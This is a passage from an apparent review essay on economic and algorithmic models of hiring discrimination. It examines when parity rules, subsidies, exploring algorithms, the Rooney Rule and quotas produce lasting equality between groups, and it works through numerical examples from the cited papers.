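This result depends on the later bar being higher than the entry bar under parity, which Hu and Chen assume. If the later bar were at 55, some members of group W would lose careers. The wage condition matters because extra skilled workers normally push the skilled wage down, which would hurt members of group W who already hold good jobs. The condition is also quite restrictive, since the wage in the model approaches its maximum only as good workers become very scarce. Hu and Chen suggest that firms might still refuse to pay more because higher pay would attract less able applicants, or because they collude. In the workshop paper, they had claimed Pareto dominance under "weak conditions".

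Even in a shortage, the claim that nobody is worse off seems too strong. The proof compares careers in the later market and ignores pay in the first job. Members of group W who lose an entry place lose that pay, which they had valued enough to train for. Group W's reputation may also be lower under parity than under group-blind hiring, because fewer of its members get in, and that would make training more expensive for the rest of the group.

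### Can the rule safely end?

Later papers differ in how firmly they report the main result. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) says the parity rule will "provably achieve" an equitable long-term equilibrium. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) also reports that the rule achieves equality, and contrasts this with the finding in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that static fairness criteria overlook the later effects of decisions on disadvantaged groups. *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations* (2022) says more cautiously that such interventions "can lead to" equality. The cautious wording is better because the proof of the result has a gap in its second step.

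Hu and Chen assert that the feedback from results to qualifications does not widen the gap, but they do not derive this. They assume only that a better reputation lowers training costs and that more training raises the chance of being qualified. Neither assumption limits how strongly qualifications respond. If qualifications responded five times as strongly as the proof allows, the gap would be multiplied each cycle by 1.2 instead of 0.24, so it would grow by a fifth each time.

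The groups could then end up with very different qualified shares while the rule is still in force. Suppose half a group qualifies when 66 per cent of its hires produce good results, the qualified share rises or falls five percentage points for each point above or below 66, and it always stays between 10 and 90 per cent. Groups that start at 80 and 40 per cent qualified move to 86 and 38 per cent after one round, and end at 90 and 10. Employers still hire the same share of each group, but only because the rule makes them, so this would be a patronizing equilibrium reached in a different way.

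Related models give some reason to worry that a group with a poor reputation may not recover. In Levin's *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (2009), better conditions may fail to help such a group, and Kim and Loury reach a similar conclusion with their reputation trap. When presenting the Hu and Chen model, Hu acknowledged that most work on collective reputation includes zones from which a group cannot recover. A strict parity rule may be strong enough to lift a group out of such a zone, but Hu and Chen's proof establishes this only if the feedback is weak.

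A smaller problem with the proof is that the fixed-point theorem needs a rule that stays the same, while F(Q) and F(U) change with the wage, which falls as more workers produce good results. The comparison between the groups still holds because both face the same wage. But the proof does not rule out a market where wages and effort keep overshooting and both groups rise and fall together without settling.

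Theorem 3.1 also includes a date after which reputations are equal, but a gap that shrinks by a constant factor each round approaches zero without reaching it. In practice, someone would have to decide how small a gap is small enough. A gap of 0.40 drops below 0.01 in the third round if each round multiplies it by 0.24, but only in the 36th if each round multiplies it by 0.9. Reputation also averages over past cohorts, so old results slow the process further. Hu said in 2017 that simulations could show how long convergence takes, but neither version of the paper includes any.

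The remaining gap matters once the rule is lifted. Exact parity would last without the rule, because groups with equal reputations have equal training costs, and a single standard then admits the same share of each. But the rule brings the groups close to parity, not all the way, so the gains last only if a market near parity moves back towards it without the rule. The stability result in Theorem 3.1 applies to a market with the rule in force, so it does not show that this happens.

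Suppose a small gap in training costs remains when employers return to one standard, and they hire 210 of every 1,000 members of group W and 190 of every 1,000 members of group B. The ablest 190 hires are alike in both groups, and 133 in each group produce good results. The other 20 hires in group W are the least able, and 10 of them produce good results. Group B's hires have the better record, with 70 per cent producing good results against 68 per cent in group W. But group B has the worse reputation because fewer of its members have jobs, which leaves it with 133 good results per 1,000 members against group W's 143.

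If that difference in reputation leads to a hiring gap of less than 20 per 1,000 in the next generation, the market drifts back to parity, but if the gap is larger, the old inequality starts to return. Hu and Chen do not work out which will happen. In their proof of Theorem 3.2, however, they state that under group-blind hiring the gap in reputation, once reputation is divided by the overall hiring rate, exceeds the gap in results. In the example, the gaps are 5 points and 1.9 points, which suggests that the old inequality could return. Hu and Chen use this result to explain how inequality can persist without a rule, but the same feedback would operate after a rule had lapsed.

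*Segregation, Education Cost, and Group Inequality* (2023) shows when equality can fail in this way. It extends a model by Bowles, Loury and Sethi, whose work Hu and Chen cite for the link between a group's standing and its training costs. Parents decide whether to pay for a child's training, and what they can afford depends partly on their neighbours' earnings. Employers treat everyone alike. If the groups mix enough and neighbours' earnings matter enough, equality is stable however much training costs. If the groups live apart, equality is more likely to be unstable when training is expensive. When it is unstable, a small lead grows, because extra skilled workers from one group lower the wage premium for skill. This discourages training in the other group, while the first group's higher earnings allow it to keep paying for training.

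The article applies this to the United States, where a standard index of residential segregation between Black and White Americans fell from 73.1 in 1980 to 59.4 in 2010, while the gap in skills persisted. It suggests that training became less affordable as a college degree replaced a high-school diploma as the mark of a skilled worker. This explanation is plausible, but the article does not test it against others. If it is right, cheaper education would help preserve the gains from a hiring rule after the rule ends.

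### Other assumptions

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the two groups have equal ability. If childhood disadvantage had already affected the abilities that matter at work, F(Q) and F(U) would differ between the groups. If they were 0.4 and 0.7 in group B instead of 0.3 and 0.6, group B's results would be 4.6 points worse even with 70 per cent of each group's hires qualified, and its reputation would never fully catch up. The proof also requires the later market to be free of bias. In Hu and Chen's model, firms judge workers only by their record of good and bad results, and a manager who marked down good work by members of group B would break the link between performance and reputation.

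Workers in the model expect today's wage to last. They also don't need to predict how employers will treat their group in future, whereas in Kim and Loury's model that prediction can decide whether a group recovers. Hu and Chen select one of many possible patterns of behaviour, in which firms in the later market hire all the workers who consistently try hard and nobody else. They note that other hiring strategies would lead to other paths, so the single outcome in the theorem is partly a result of this choice.

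Neither version of the paper fits the model to data or specifies a particular form for the cost functions. In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) redrew the model as a causal diagram, in which wages, group reputations and the share of good workers shape each cohort's choices, and those choices feed back into the next period. A researcher could use the diagram to change one assumption at a time, such as the strength of the feedback, but Creager and colleagues ran no experiments on it.

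Hu and Chen admit that outcomes on the way to equality are "by no means guaranteed to satisfy any notions of fairness". In the example with separate training standards, an applicant from group W with 18 months of training is rejected while one from group B with 16 months gets a place. Hu also accepted that the whole burden falls on entry employers, who hire less productively for a time. A government could instead subsidise training and let employers hire without regard to group, or press for progress towards parity without requiring full parity. Hu had not studied either option.

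The theorem also requires every entry employer to comply. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) simulated a market in which only some do. Each round, 1,250 new applicants joined the pool and fifty employers hired ten people each. The disadvantaged group had lower average scores, and when no employer complied, its hiring rate was about three-quarters of the other group's. Complying employers hired in proportion to each group's share of all applicants, while the rest hired the highest scorers. Applicants gradually moved towards whichever kind of employer accepted more of their group.

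In simulations by Dai and colleagues, compliance by 80 per cent of employers achieved only about half of the possible gain when the disadvantaged group made up a quarter of the population, and none of it when the group made up half. The group's members crowded into the complying firms, which had a fixed share of places for them, and the other firms hired even fewer of them than before. If complying firms instead matched the mix of their own applicants, compliance by about 30 per cent was enough for overall parity when the group was a quarter of the population, but the other firms then employed none of its members. Applicants' scores in these simulations never respond to hiring, so the results leave open whether partial compliance could still start the rise in reputation on which Hu and Chen rely.

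## Models in which employers lack data about a group

In Hu and Chen's model, firms can always see how well a group's members have performed. But an employer that has hired few people from a group has almost no record of their performance. If those few hires performed badly, the employer may stop hiring from the group, and then it never learns whether those hires were typical. This can happen even if the employer is not prejudiced and the groups are equally able.

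Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, and must choose between the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) and others that might turn out better (exploration). Komiyama and Noda (2020) applied this idea to hiring in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*. Each firm in their model hires once, so it has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later firms.

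### Two bad hires

Suppose workers in groups W and B both produce 50 on average. Each applicant's CV also reveals a personal adjustment, equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10. The employer adds this to its estimate of the group's average and hires the applicant with the highest total. It has hired hundreds of people from group W, and knows that their average is 50, but only two from group B. Those two workers' outputs, minus their personal adjustments, were 30 and 40, so the employer estimates group B's average at 35.

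One member of group B applies for each vacancy and is hired only if they beat every applicant from group W. The table shows the probability that they do.

| Rivals from group W | If the employer puts B's average at 35 | At 47 | At 50 (the truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 2.8 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 7.7 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 46 million | 1 in 66 | 1 in 11 |

With one rival, the employer still hires from group B occasionally, and the results gradually correct its estimate. It almost never hires from the group when there are ten rivals, so it gets no results that would correct the wrong estimate.

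Suppose a subsidy leads the employer to hire eight more people from group B, and they produce 50 on average. The estimate rises to 47. Even against ten rivals, the applicant from group B is now hired for one vacancy in 66, and each new hire tends to bring the estimate closer to the true value. The subsidy can therefore stop, although the estimate is still too low.

In these models, good and bad luck do not cancel out, because an employer that overestimates a group hires more of its members and discovers its mistake, while an employer that underestimates a group stops considering its members and so does not discover its mistake. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) likewise find that a small difference in employers' starting beliefs can lead to a large difference in workers' earnings, although in some markets early discrimination corrects itself.

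### When the mistake becomes permanent

In Komiyama and Noda's model, the skill of a worker from group g is

y = x·θ_g + ε

where x stands for what firms can observe, such as grades and references, θ_g is how those observations translate into skill for that group, and ε is unpredictable. The true θ is the same for both groups, but firms do not know this. They estimate it separately for each group from the results of everyone hired so far, and they share all their data. Komiyama and Noda defend the separate estimates on the ground that similar evidence can mean different things. Letters of recommendation for women, for example, differ systematically from those for men.

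Regret in these models measures the loss from hiring mistakes. It is the sum, over all hires, of the difference in expected skill between the best applicant and the one the firm chose. If regret grows in proportion to the number of hires, N, firms never stop losing skill to hiring mistakes. If it grows like √N, the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero, because a hundred times as many hires bring only ten times the total loss.

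When each vacancy has one applicant from each group, regret grows no faster than √N even without a policy (Theorem 1; here and below, the rates ignore logarithmic factors). Firms sometimes see a weak majority applicant and a strong minority applicant, hire the minority applicant, and learn about the minority group. They learn less this way when applicants within a group are similar, because a minority applicant then seldom stands out enough to overcome the firm's low estimate.

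Komiyama and Noda's Theorem 2 covers a market of N hires in which each vacancy has one minority applicant and more than log₂N majority applicants, and employers observe a single characteristic. Regret grows in proportion to N because there is a substantial probability that firms never hire from the minority again after a short initial phase. Komiyama and Noda describe the required imbalance as small, but it means about ten majority applicants per minority applicant for 1,000 hires, and about twenty for a million. That may describe a small ethnic minority, or women in a few trades, but not women in most occupations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so milder imbalances could also do harm. In simulations of 1,000 hires, repeated 4,000 times, they kept two minority applicants per vacancy and raised the number of majority applicants from 2 to 100. Permanent exclusion was rare with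 two majority applicants and became more frequent as their number grew.

The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) compares this outcome to a "learning trap". The trap would be harder to escape if firms shared only some of their data, as real firms surely do, or if workers chose whether to train, as they do in Coate and Loury's model.

### Paying firms to learn

Komiyama and Noda's first remedy is a subsidy based on upper confidence bounds. An upper confidence bound is the highest estimate reasonably consistent with the data. In the example, suppose that individual results vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 15, and the bound is two standard errors above the estimate. Group B's bound after two hires is 35 + 2 × 15/√2, or about 56. Group W's bound after 500 hires is about 51. The government pays the firm the difference between the bound and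 the estimate for whomever it hires, which is 21 for a member of group B and 1 for a member of group W. With this subsidy, an applicant from group B with a good CV can be chosen over ten rivals.

The payments shrink as results come in, and Komiyama and Noda prove that regret and total spending both grow no faster than √N (Theorems 3 and 4). The payments never stop entirely, so Komiyama and Noda also propose a hybrid version that ends the subsidy once the remaining uncertainty about an applicant is small compared with the ordinary differences between applicants. After that, strong minority applicants are hired often enough for firms to keep learning without being paid. With the simplest setting of this rule, the subsidy in the example would end once the employer had hired 27 people from group B, when its estimate would be about 49.

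Under the hybrid version, regret still grows no faster than √N, while total spending hardly grows with the number of hires (Theorem 5). In the simulations, the hybrid version never left the minority permanently excluded. It also produced less regret than the permanent subsidy, probably because the permanent subsidy led firms to hire too many minority workers after the firms had learned enough about the group.

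A compulsory hiring phase of fixed length, which is closer to a quota, can also make permanent exclusion uncommon. In the simulations, the phase had to last at least 50 hires, about eight of them from the minority. The hybrid subsidy cost less than any compulsory phase of 20 hires or more because it subsidizes the hires from which firms learn most.

### An algorithm that explores

A large employer that keeps its own records could explore without a subsidy. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company, whose recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their CVs alone. Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose whom to interview among people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. A conventional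 algorithm chose the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus to that estimate for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in its data, and so chose those with the highest upper confidence bound.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
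| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |
| Conventional algorithm with a quota | about 19% | about 10% |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13 per cent of the pool, and the exploring algorithm would have interviewed them at about twice the rate of everyone else. When it had no access to race, ethnicity and gender, 14 per cent of the applicants it chose were still Black or Hispanic, and the quality of its choices fell only slightly. Both algorithms also chose more women than the recruiters did.

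The change in group shares among interviewees cannot explain all of the quota's poor result. The quota required interviewees to mirror the applicant pool within each batch of 100 applications, which moved about 17 of every 100 interviews from one group to another compared with the unconstrained algorithm. Even if every displaced applicant would have been hired and none of the replacements were, the share of interviewees hired would have fallen only to about 15 per cent. Li and colleagues blame the rigid timing, which forced the algorithm to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch however many good ones applied. A quota applied over a whole year might do much better.

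Nobody used the algorithms to make real decisions, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants who were not interviewed would have fared, using the outcomes of similar applicants who were. This method would overstate the algorithms' performance if recruiters could spot weaknesses that the data missed. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants whom stricter recruiters selected were no more likely to be hired, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting such weaknesses. Li and colleagues define "quality" as whether the company would hire the applicant, so the measure may include its managers' biases.

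The exploring algorithm chose about as many Black and Hispanic applicants at the end of the 16 months as at the start. This is only weak evidence that the pattern would last, because Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm had learned much in that time.

### What an interview rule adds

The Rooney Rule is easier to introduce than a subsidy. Komiyama and Noda model it by letting each firm interview two finalists, with each interview revealing something new about the candidate. Without the rule, firms may choose two majority finalists every time, so a minority can stay excluded as before (Theorem 6). The rule requires one finalist from each group, which gives an underestimated candidate a chance to do well in the interview, get the job and add to the data. Firms then learn to choose as well as the rule permits (Theorem 7), though this may take a very long time if interviews reveal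 little.

The rule becomes harmful once firms have learned to judge applicants correctly. If ten majority applicants and one minority applicant come from equally able groups, the minority applicant will be among the best two only two times in eleven. In the other nine, a stronger majority candidate, who might have got the job, loses an interview because of the rule. This loss recurs at every vacancy, so regret grows in proportion to the number of vacancies, N (Theorem 8). In the simulations, a permanent rule produced more regret than no rule. Dropping it after the first 100 of 1,000 vacancies gave less regret and fairer hiring.

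Other work on the Rooney Rule assumes that recruiters are biased. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a panel that unconsciously marks down every minority candidate by the same factor, and finds conditions in which the rule improves a single shortlist. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) lets the panel learn over many rounds. Suppose the panel values minority candidates at half their true worth, and shortlists two majority candidates and one minority candidate, each truly worth 90. It expects a total of 225 but finds 270. Under the paper's updating formula, with suitable starting values, this difference raises the average factor from 0.50 to about 0.55.

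A panel can be surprised by a minority candidate only if it shortlists one, and a biased panel facing many applicants rarely does. Celis and colleagues prove that without the rule, the panel's progress slows almost in proportion to the number of applicants. With the rule, their guaranteed rate of progress depends on the length of the shortlist and the minority's share of applicants, but not on the number of applicants.

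Even without the rule, the panel in this model eventually loses its bias, so the rule only speeds up the process. The improvement would outlast the rule, largely because of the model's assumptions. Minority candidates can never turn out worse than a biased panel expects, so its bias never grows. The panel learns the true worth of everyone it shortlists, whereas Komiyama and Noda's firms learn the full skill only of the person they hire. Celis and colleagues also exclude panels that are openly biased or that interview minority candidates only for show.

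Celis and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 76 people. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose 10 of 100 coloured tiles and then saw the true values of their choices. Half of the tiles were blue, and their displayed values were about two-thirds of the true ones. An unbiased chooser would take about five blue tiles. Over the last 15 rounds, participants who had to take at least one averaged 4.0, against 2.5 for the others. This suggests that they were learning about the tiles' value and not only following the rule. But their total score was slightly lower (87 per cent of a benchmark, against 89), so the rule may also have worked as a hint to pick blue. The rule stayed in place throughout, so the experiment does not show whether participants would have kept choosing as many blue tiles without it.

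### Beliefs that data do not correct

More data may not correct employers' low estimate of a group's ability if they attribute unexpectedly good results to effort. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, no result can change that estimate. Suppose the group's true ability averages 50 and its members' effort adds 10, but employers believe the group's ability averages 45. When results average 60, employers conclude that effort added 15 and keep their estimate of ability at 45.

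Managers then assess the group more closely, because they think its effort yields results, and its members respond by working harder. If the market rewards effort as well as ability, the pay gap can close or even reverse while the stereotype persists. Equal results during a hiring programme would then be weak evidence that the programme could safely end. The fixed belief is an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence of how common such beliefs are.

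Employers can also learn a lot about individuals and still misjudge their group. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, study employers who are wrong about how many of a group's members are skilled but correctly interpret each worker's record given that belief. They cite Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), who found signs that users of the question-and-answer site StackExchange misjudge women's and men's abilities. In Bohren and her co-authors' model, better information about individuals narrows the gap between groups, but Escudé and colleagues find that this holds only under strict conditions.

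Suppose that half of each group is skilled and produces 100, and the other half produces nothing, but employers believe that only 20 per cent of group W and 5 per cent of group B are skilled. With no information about individuals, they pay each worker in group W 20 and each worker in group B 5. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time raises average pay to about 28 and 9, so the gap widens from 15 to 19. A perfect test would close the gap. A programme that gives employers only a little evidence about group B could therefore leave the groups further apart. Employers' belief about the group never changes in this model, so new applicants without a record would face the same belief after the programme ended.

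In Komiyama and Noda's model, by contrast, employers revise their view of the whole group with every hire. The subsidy can be temporary because the results of those hires stay on record after it ends, much as contractors could keep the better screening methods that Miller describes. The timing still matters, and Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment in which the effects of affirmative action faded when it ended before beliefs had changed. Records can also go out of date. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicant quality over time, the exploring algorithm learned about those changes more effectively.

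Accurate data preserve the gains only if the groups are equally productive. In that case, employers who draw the right conclusions from what they see have no reason to return to their old hiring pattern. If group B really did produce 35 on average, the subsidised hires would confirm the employer's low estimate, and hiring from group B would fall again when the payments stopped.

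## Algorithmic hiring rules that change the pool of applicants

In the bandit models, workers' abilities stay the same and only employers' estimates of them change. In another family of models, the algorithm's assessments are as accurate as its data allow, but its decisions affect who will be qualified in the next round. People who are hired may learn from the job or stop trying, and those who are rejected may retrain or give up. If the algorithm applies the same rule year after year, these reactions can narrow or widen the gap between groups.

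### A model with four probabilities

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, sum up the reactions in four numbers for each group. Each number is the probability that a person will be qualified in the next round:

- T11 for a qualified person whom the employer accepts
- T10 for a qualified person whom it rejects
- T01 for an unqualified person whom it accepts
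- T00 for an unqualified person whom it rejects.

The employer sees only a score. It accepts everyone above a cut-off, which it sets to maximise its immediate profit. Let x be the share of a group that is qualified, a₁ the share of its qualified members who reach the cut-off, and a₀ the share of its unqualified members who do. Then

x(next) = x[a₁T11 + (1 − a₁)T10] + (1 − x)[a₀T01 + (1 − a₀)T00]

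The group is in a steady state when the number of people becoming qualified equals the number who stop being qualified. As in Coate and Loury's model, the cut-off falls as x rises.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. In both groups, scores average 5 among qualified people and −5 among unqualified people, with a standard deviation of 5. The employer gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one. Group W's probabilities, in the order listed above, are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Group B's are 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so its members lose their qualifications more often after being hired and seldom gain any after being rejected. Without a constraint, the qualified share of group B settles at 25.5 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 members of group B in one round.

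| Members of group B | Number | Chance of being qualified next round | Qualified next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 173 | 0.7 | 121 |
| Qualified, rejected | 82 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 46 | 0.5 | 23 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 699 | 0.1 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 255 |

Group W settles at 78.4 per cent. An applicant who scores 0 then gets the job if they belong to group W but not if they belong to group B.

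Zhang and colleagues compare two constraints, statistical parity and equal opportunity. Equal opportunity requires the employer to accept the same share of each group's qualified members. In this example, a score means the same thing in both groups, so equal opportunity amounts to group-blind hiring with a single cut-off.

| Constraint | Group W qualified | Group B qualified | Cut-off for W | Cut-off for B |
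|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 25.5% | −3.2 | 2.7 |
| Equal opportunity | 72.7% | 34.1% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Parity | 68.0% | 41.0% | 1.3 | −2.3 |

Parity halves the gap, from 53 points to 27, mainly because the employer accepts more unqualified members of group B, 174 per 1,000 instead of 46. Half of them are qualified by the next round, compared with a tenth of those the employer turns away. But about 10 points of the 26-point reduction come from group W's decline, since the employer now accepts fewer of its members.

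The parity steady state is also a patronizing equilibrium, because the employer holds group B to a lower standard for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule ended, group B's qualified share would fall to 36, 32, 30, 28 and 27 per cent over the next five rounds and eventually return to 25.5 per cent. Keeping the rule for longer would not prevent this reversion, because the market has only one steady state without a constraint. Zhang and colleagues keep their constraints in force permanently and do not study what happens when they are removed. Their theorems also cover only markets with a single steady state, and such a market must revert completely if it settles at all.

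Changing the probabilities themselves could have a lasting effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the four raises the group's steady-state qualified share. Suppose a training scheme raised from 0.1 to 0.3 the chance that an unqualified member of group B becomes qualified after a rejection. Half the group would then be qualified without any constraint on hiring, more than under parity. The gain would last as long as the probability stayed at that level.

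### When a constraint widens the gap

Whether a constraint helps depends mostly on how people react to being accepted. Both constraints narrow the gap if getting a job helps people, so that accepted people are more likely than rejected ones to be qualified next time. Both widen it if getting a job makes people complacent. This theorem assumes that scores mean the same thing in both groups. In one of the random examples that Zhang and colleagues report for the first case, the gap is 61 points without a constraint, 49 under equal opportunity and 36 under parity. In one for the second case, it grows from 39 points without a constraint to 42 under equal opportunity and 43 under parity. Coate and Loury give a similar explanation, but in their model workers lose interest in training because an easier standard makes it less worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues instead assume the loss of motivation.

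Many real jobs probably help some people and make others complacent. A job might turn unqualified recruits into good workers while qualified recruits put in less effort. Zhang and colleagues find that in such mixed cases, a slight change in the probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

Biased scores can also cause a gap, even if the two groups react identically. If unqualified members of group B score lower than unqualified members of group W, the employer mistakenly hires more unqualified people from group W, who benefit if having a job improves their later prospects. Equal opportunity narrows this gap if the employer gains enough from good hires relative to what it loses from bad ones. Parity may narrow the gap or reverse it. In all nine random examples, parity left a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points, and in five of them group W ended up very slightly behind. But if the groups would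 have become equal without a constraint, and the same score means something different for each group, either constraint makes them unequal.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations starting from American credit score data, in which 34 per cent of Black borrowers and 76 per cent of White borrowers repaid. When both groups reacted to decisions in the same way, parity generally led to equal repayment rates, while equal opportunity sometimes widened the gap. When Black borrowers had less chance of improving, the gap grew. The scores were real, but the researchers invented the reactions, so the simulations don't show how actual borrowers would behave. In other simulations, based on criminal reoffending data, some combinations of probabilities made the rate swing back and forth without settling.

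### Markets with more than one steady state

The model in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) allows for several steady states, separated by tipping points. The employer knows who is qualified, and the share of a group that it selects affects how many of that group are qualified later. It can comply with parity by rejecting qualified members of group W or by accepting unqualified members of group B, and it chooses whichever reduces its payoff less. If a qualified hire adds 1 to its payoff and an unqualified hire subtracts 3, it accepts unqualified members of group B only when group W makes up more than 75 per cent of the population.

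If the employer rejects qualified members of group W, it treats group B exactly as it did before the rule. Group B's level of qualification therefore stays the same, and group W's falls to match it. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that this produces equality as long as qualified people find it easier to be qualified next time than unqualified people do, and group B does not start exactly at a tipping point. If the employer instead accepts unqualified members of group B, group W is unaffected, and group B may catch up or may stop improving before it does.

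Mouzannar and colleagues apply parity in every period, but their model implies what would happen if it were removed. Once the groups are equal, the rule no longer changes any decision, and both groups are at a steady state of the unconstrained market. Equality would therefore persist without the rule, at either the higher or the lower level. Where group B is catching up, the rule could end as soon as group B passed the last tipping point below group W. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, equality would not persist without the rule, because the unconstrained market has only one steady state. The number of steady states is an assumption in both papers, so a government would need evidence of the actual number before deciding that a rule could be temporary.

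Equality may be fragile even with several steady states. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, by Lydia Liu and colleagues, examines the long run. Liu had earlier studied a single round of decisions, with different colleagues, in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. Workers in the newer model decide whether to train, as in Coate and Loury's, but the same score can mean different things in different groups. Suppose a score above 0.3 shows that a worker in group W has trained, but in group B only a score above 0.6 does. The groups are the same size, a job is worth 0.7 to a worker, training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an employer loses as much from a bad hire as it gains from a good one.

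If the employer must use one cut-off for everybody, the market has two stable steady states. In one, the cut-off is 0.3, and 70 per cent of group W and 35 per cent of group B train. In the other, the cut-off is 0.6, and 40 per cent of group W and 70 per cent of group B train. A third steady state has a cut-off of about 0.46, at which 54 per cent of each group trains, but it is unstable. If a temporary rule brought the groups to that point and the employer then returned to group-blind hiring, any small disturbance would make their training rates diverge again.

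With a separate cut-off for each group, 70 per cent of each would train, because in the example an employer who knows a worker's group can tell perfectly from the score whether that worker is trained. When scores are less reliable, separate cut-offs can hurt a group that starts with few trained members. Subsidising training is safer because it raises the share of the disadvantaged group who train even when scores are unreliable, though the other group may train less.

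### Other ways in which decisions affect applicants

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* assumes that failure harms the person selected. Its main example is lending, where repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. In a hiring version, success in a job might raise a worker's standing by 1 point and failure might lower it by 2. Being hired then helps, on average, anyone whose chance of success exceeds about 67 per cent. If an employer hires only people with at least an 80 per cent chance, a small move towards parity helps the group because it adds workers with chances between 67 and 80 per cent. A larger move also adds workers with chances below 67 per cent, and the group's average standing can fall. Parity is less likely to do harm when the employer has been underestimating the group. The model assumes that rejection has no effect, and it covers only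 one round of selection.

Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, assume that people copy the qualifications of someone the algorithm treated better if the reward exceeds the effort. Effort depends on how far a person must rise in rank within their own group. Suppose a test score of 70 is at the 60th percentile in group W and the 90th in group B. The median member of group W must rise 10 percentiles to reach it, an effort of 0.1, and the median member of group B must rise 40, an effort of 0.4. If the higher score brings each of them a reward of 0.2, only the member of group W tries for it. Heidari and colleagues find that different algorithms can change the groups' qualifications in very different ways.

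*Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) models college admissions followed by hiring. The college sees a noisy exam result, and the employer sees a noisy grade. Even if the college applies one standard to everybody, the employer will want better grades from the group with lower average ability, because more of that group's successful applicants got in by luck. Kannan and colleagues show that as long as grades carry some information, no admissions rule that favours higher exam scores can make employers with differing hiring costs all ignore group membership. A college could make them all ignore it by setting a high common standard and not reporting grades. Applicants' abilities are fixed in this model, so a preference in admissions produces no lasting improvement for a later employer to discover.

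None of these papers on feedback studies a constraint that is imposed and then removed. Hu and Chen come closest, since their rule stops applying when employers would comply without it.

### Quotas in matching markets

The models so far have one employer, or many that act alike. In a matching market, applicants also choose between employers, and a constraint on one employer can displace people at another. Suppose Firm 1 has two jobs and Firm 2 has one. Will and Walt belong to group W, and Bea belongs to group B. Firm 1 ranks them Will, Walt, Bea, and Firm 2 ranks them Walt, Bea, Will. Both men prefer Firm 1, and Bea prefers Firm 2. Each applicant applies to their preferred firm first and, if rejected, to the other. Firm 1 hires Will and Walt, and Firm 2 hires Bea, so all three get their first choice.

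Now suppose a rule forbids Firm 1 from hiring more than one member of group W. Firm 1 turns Walt away, so he applies to Firm 2, which prefers him to Bea. Bea ends up at Firm 1, her second choice. Firm 1's workforce now looks balanced, but the rule has harmed the only person it was meant to help. Reserving a job works better here. If Firm 1 had to reserve one job for group B but could give it to Walt when nobody from group B applied, Bea would stay at Firm 2.

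Rankings and preferences are fixed in this example, so lifting the rule would restore the original job assignments in the next round. If the firms also read group B's applications less accurately, as in Phelps's theory, a cap on hires from group W would not by itself make them read those applications more accurately. A quota in a matching market can have lasting effects only if something else changes while it is in force, such as what firms know or what applicants want.

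### What job platforms have shown

Job platforms usually intervene earlier than in these models. They change the order in which recruiters see candidates and leave the choice to the recruiter. Geyik and colleagues (2019) describe a test of one such fair-ranking method on LinkedIn's recruitment platform. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method improved measures of fairness without affecting business results.

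*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) examined whether greater visibility in a ranking changes who gets chosen, using LinkedIn's fair ranking method and the ranking of the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. In the experiment, 1,079 American crowdworkers each chose four candidates from lists of seven men and three women. Fair ranking helped the women overall, but how much it helped depended on the job and on the candidates' profiles.

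Fabris and colleagues asked 142 crowdworkers in Europe to shortlist candidates for ten jobs. Half of the candidates had European names and half had non-European names, and the study made the two groups equally suitable. When the list was in order of suitability, candidates with non-European names were 12 per cent less likely to be shortlisted. A second list, which favoured European names, raised the difference to 22 per cent, enough to fail the American four-fifths rule. A third list, which favoured non-European names, cut it to 1 per cent. Although the third list gave candidates with non-European names as large an advantage in visibility as the second gave those with European names, the two groups were shortlisted at nearly equal rates.

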